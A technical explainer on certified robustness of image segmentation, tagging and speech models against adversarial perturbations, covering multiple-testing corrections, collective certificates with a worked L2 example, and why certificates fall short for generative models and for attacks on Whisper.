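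Testing so many pixels at once creates a statistical problem. With an error rate of 0.1% for each pixel, up to 500 of the certificates for a half-million-pixel image could be wrong. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of pixels, so each label needs more votes. At $\tau=75\%$ with 100 copies, a label needs 89 votes to certify a single pixel, but 98 if half a million pixels are certified together. With 1,000 copies, about 83% of the votes is enough to certify them all, so more sampling mainly reduces abstentions.

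Certification guarantees that the attacker can't change a pixel's predicted label, but that label can still be wrong. A useful evaluation therefore has to report how many pixels are both certified and correct.

### One perturbation for all outputs

An attacker has to use the same perturbation against every pixel in an image. Counting certified pixels one at a time instead assumes that the attacker can use the best perturbation against each pixel separately. Schuchardt and colleagues account for the shared perturbation in their collective certificates, which bound how many outputs an attacker can change at once.

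For example, a tagger might label each word of a nine-word sentence by looking only at that word and its immediate neighbours. If an attacker can replace any one word, certifying each tag separately guarantees none of them, because every tag has some word whose replacement might change it. But replacing one word can affect at most three tags, so a certificate that covers all the tags together can guarantee that at least six stay the same.

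The same reasoning works with an $L_2$ budget. Suppose an image has four quarters, the labels in each quarter depend only on its pixels, and each quarter has a certified radius of 0.3. To change labels in $k$ quarters, an attacker must perturb each of them by at least 0.3, so the whole perturbation has an $L_2$ norm of at least $0.3\sqrt{k}$.

| Attacker's $L_2$ budget | Quarters guaranteed separately | Quarters guaranteed collectively |
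|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

When the areas of influence overlap, the defender has to compute how an attacker would best divide the budget among the parts of the input. Solving this exactly can be slow. The defender can instead solve an easier version that gives the attacker more freedom, and the resulting guarantee is still valid but weaker.

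The gain from a collective certificate depends on each output using only part of the input, but PSPNet and transformer-based networks use the whole image. If the labels in each quarter of the image depended on all the pixels, one change of size 0.3 might break all four quarters, and the collective certificate would be no better than the separate ones. One can instead add light noise near the region being labeled and heavy noise farther away, so that distant pixels have little influence on the vote. But each region then needs its own set of noisy copies, so four regions need four times as many runs.

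### Systems beyond the reach of certificates

These methods are hard to apply to generative models because every noisy copy requires a complete output. A diffusion edit with 100 denoising steps and 1,000 copies would take 100,000 runs of the denoiser. A vision-language model would have to write 1,000 answers, and the centre of those answers is hard to define because two answers with the same meaning can share few words.

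In speech recognition, the certified radius can be much smaller than the change made by a successful attack, even when the sampling is computationally feasible. For example, a five-second recording at 16 kHz has 80,000 samples. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, smoothing noise with a tenth of that amplitude might leave the transcript readable. The certified radius is then at most 0.038, even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree. The attack that gave Whisper large a word error rate of 34% added noise with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. In this example, that is an $L_2$ change of about 0.28, or seven times the radius.

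A defender could certify a single decision inside such a system, like Whisper's choice of language, more easily than the whole transcript. None of these certificates would cover the sound that mutes Whisper, because it lengthens the recording and the proofs cover only changes that keep the input the same length.
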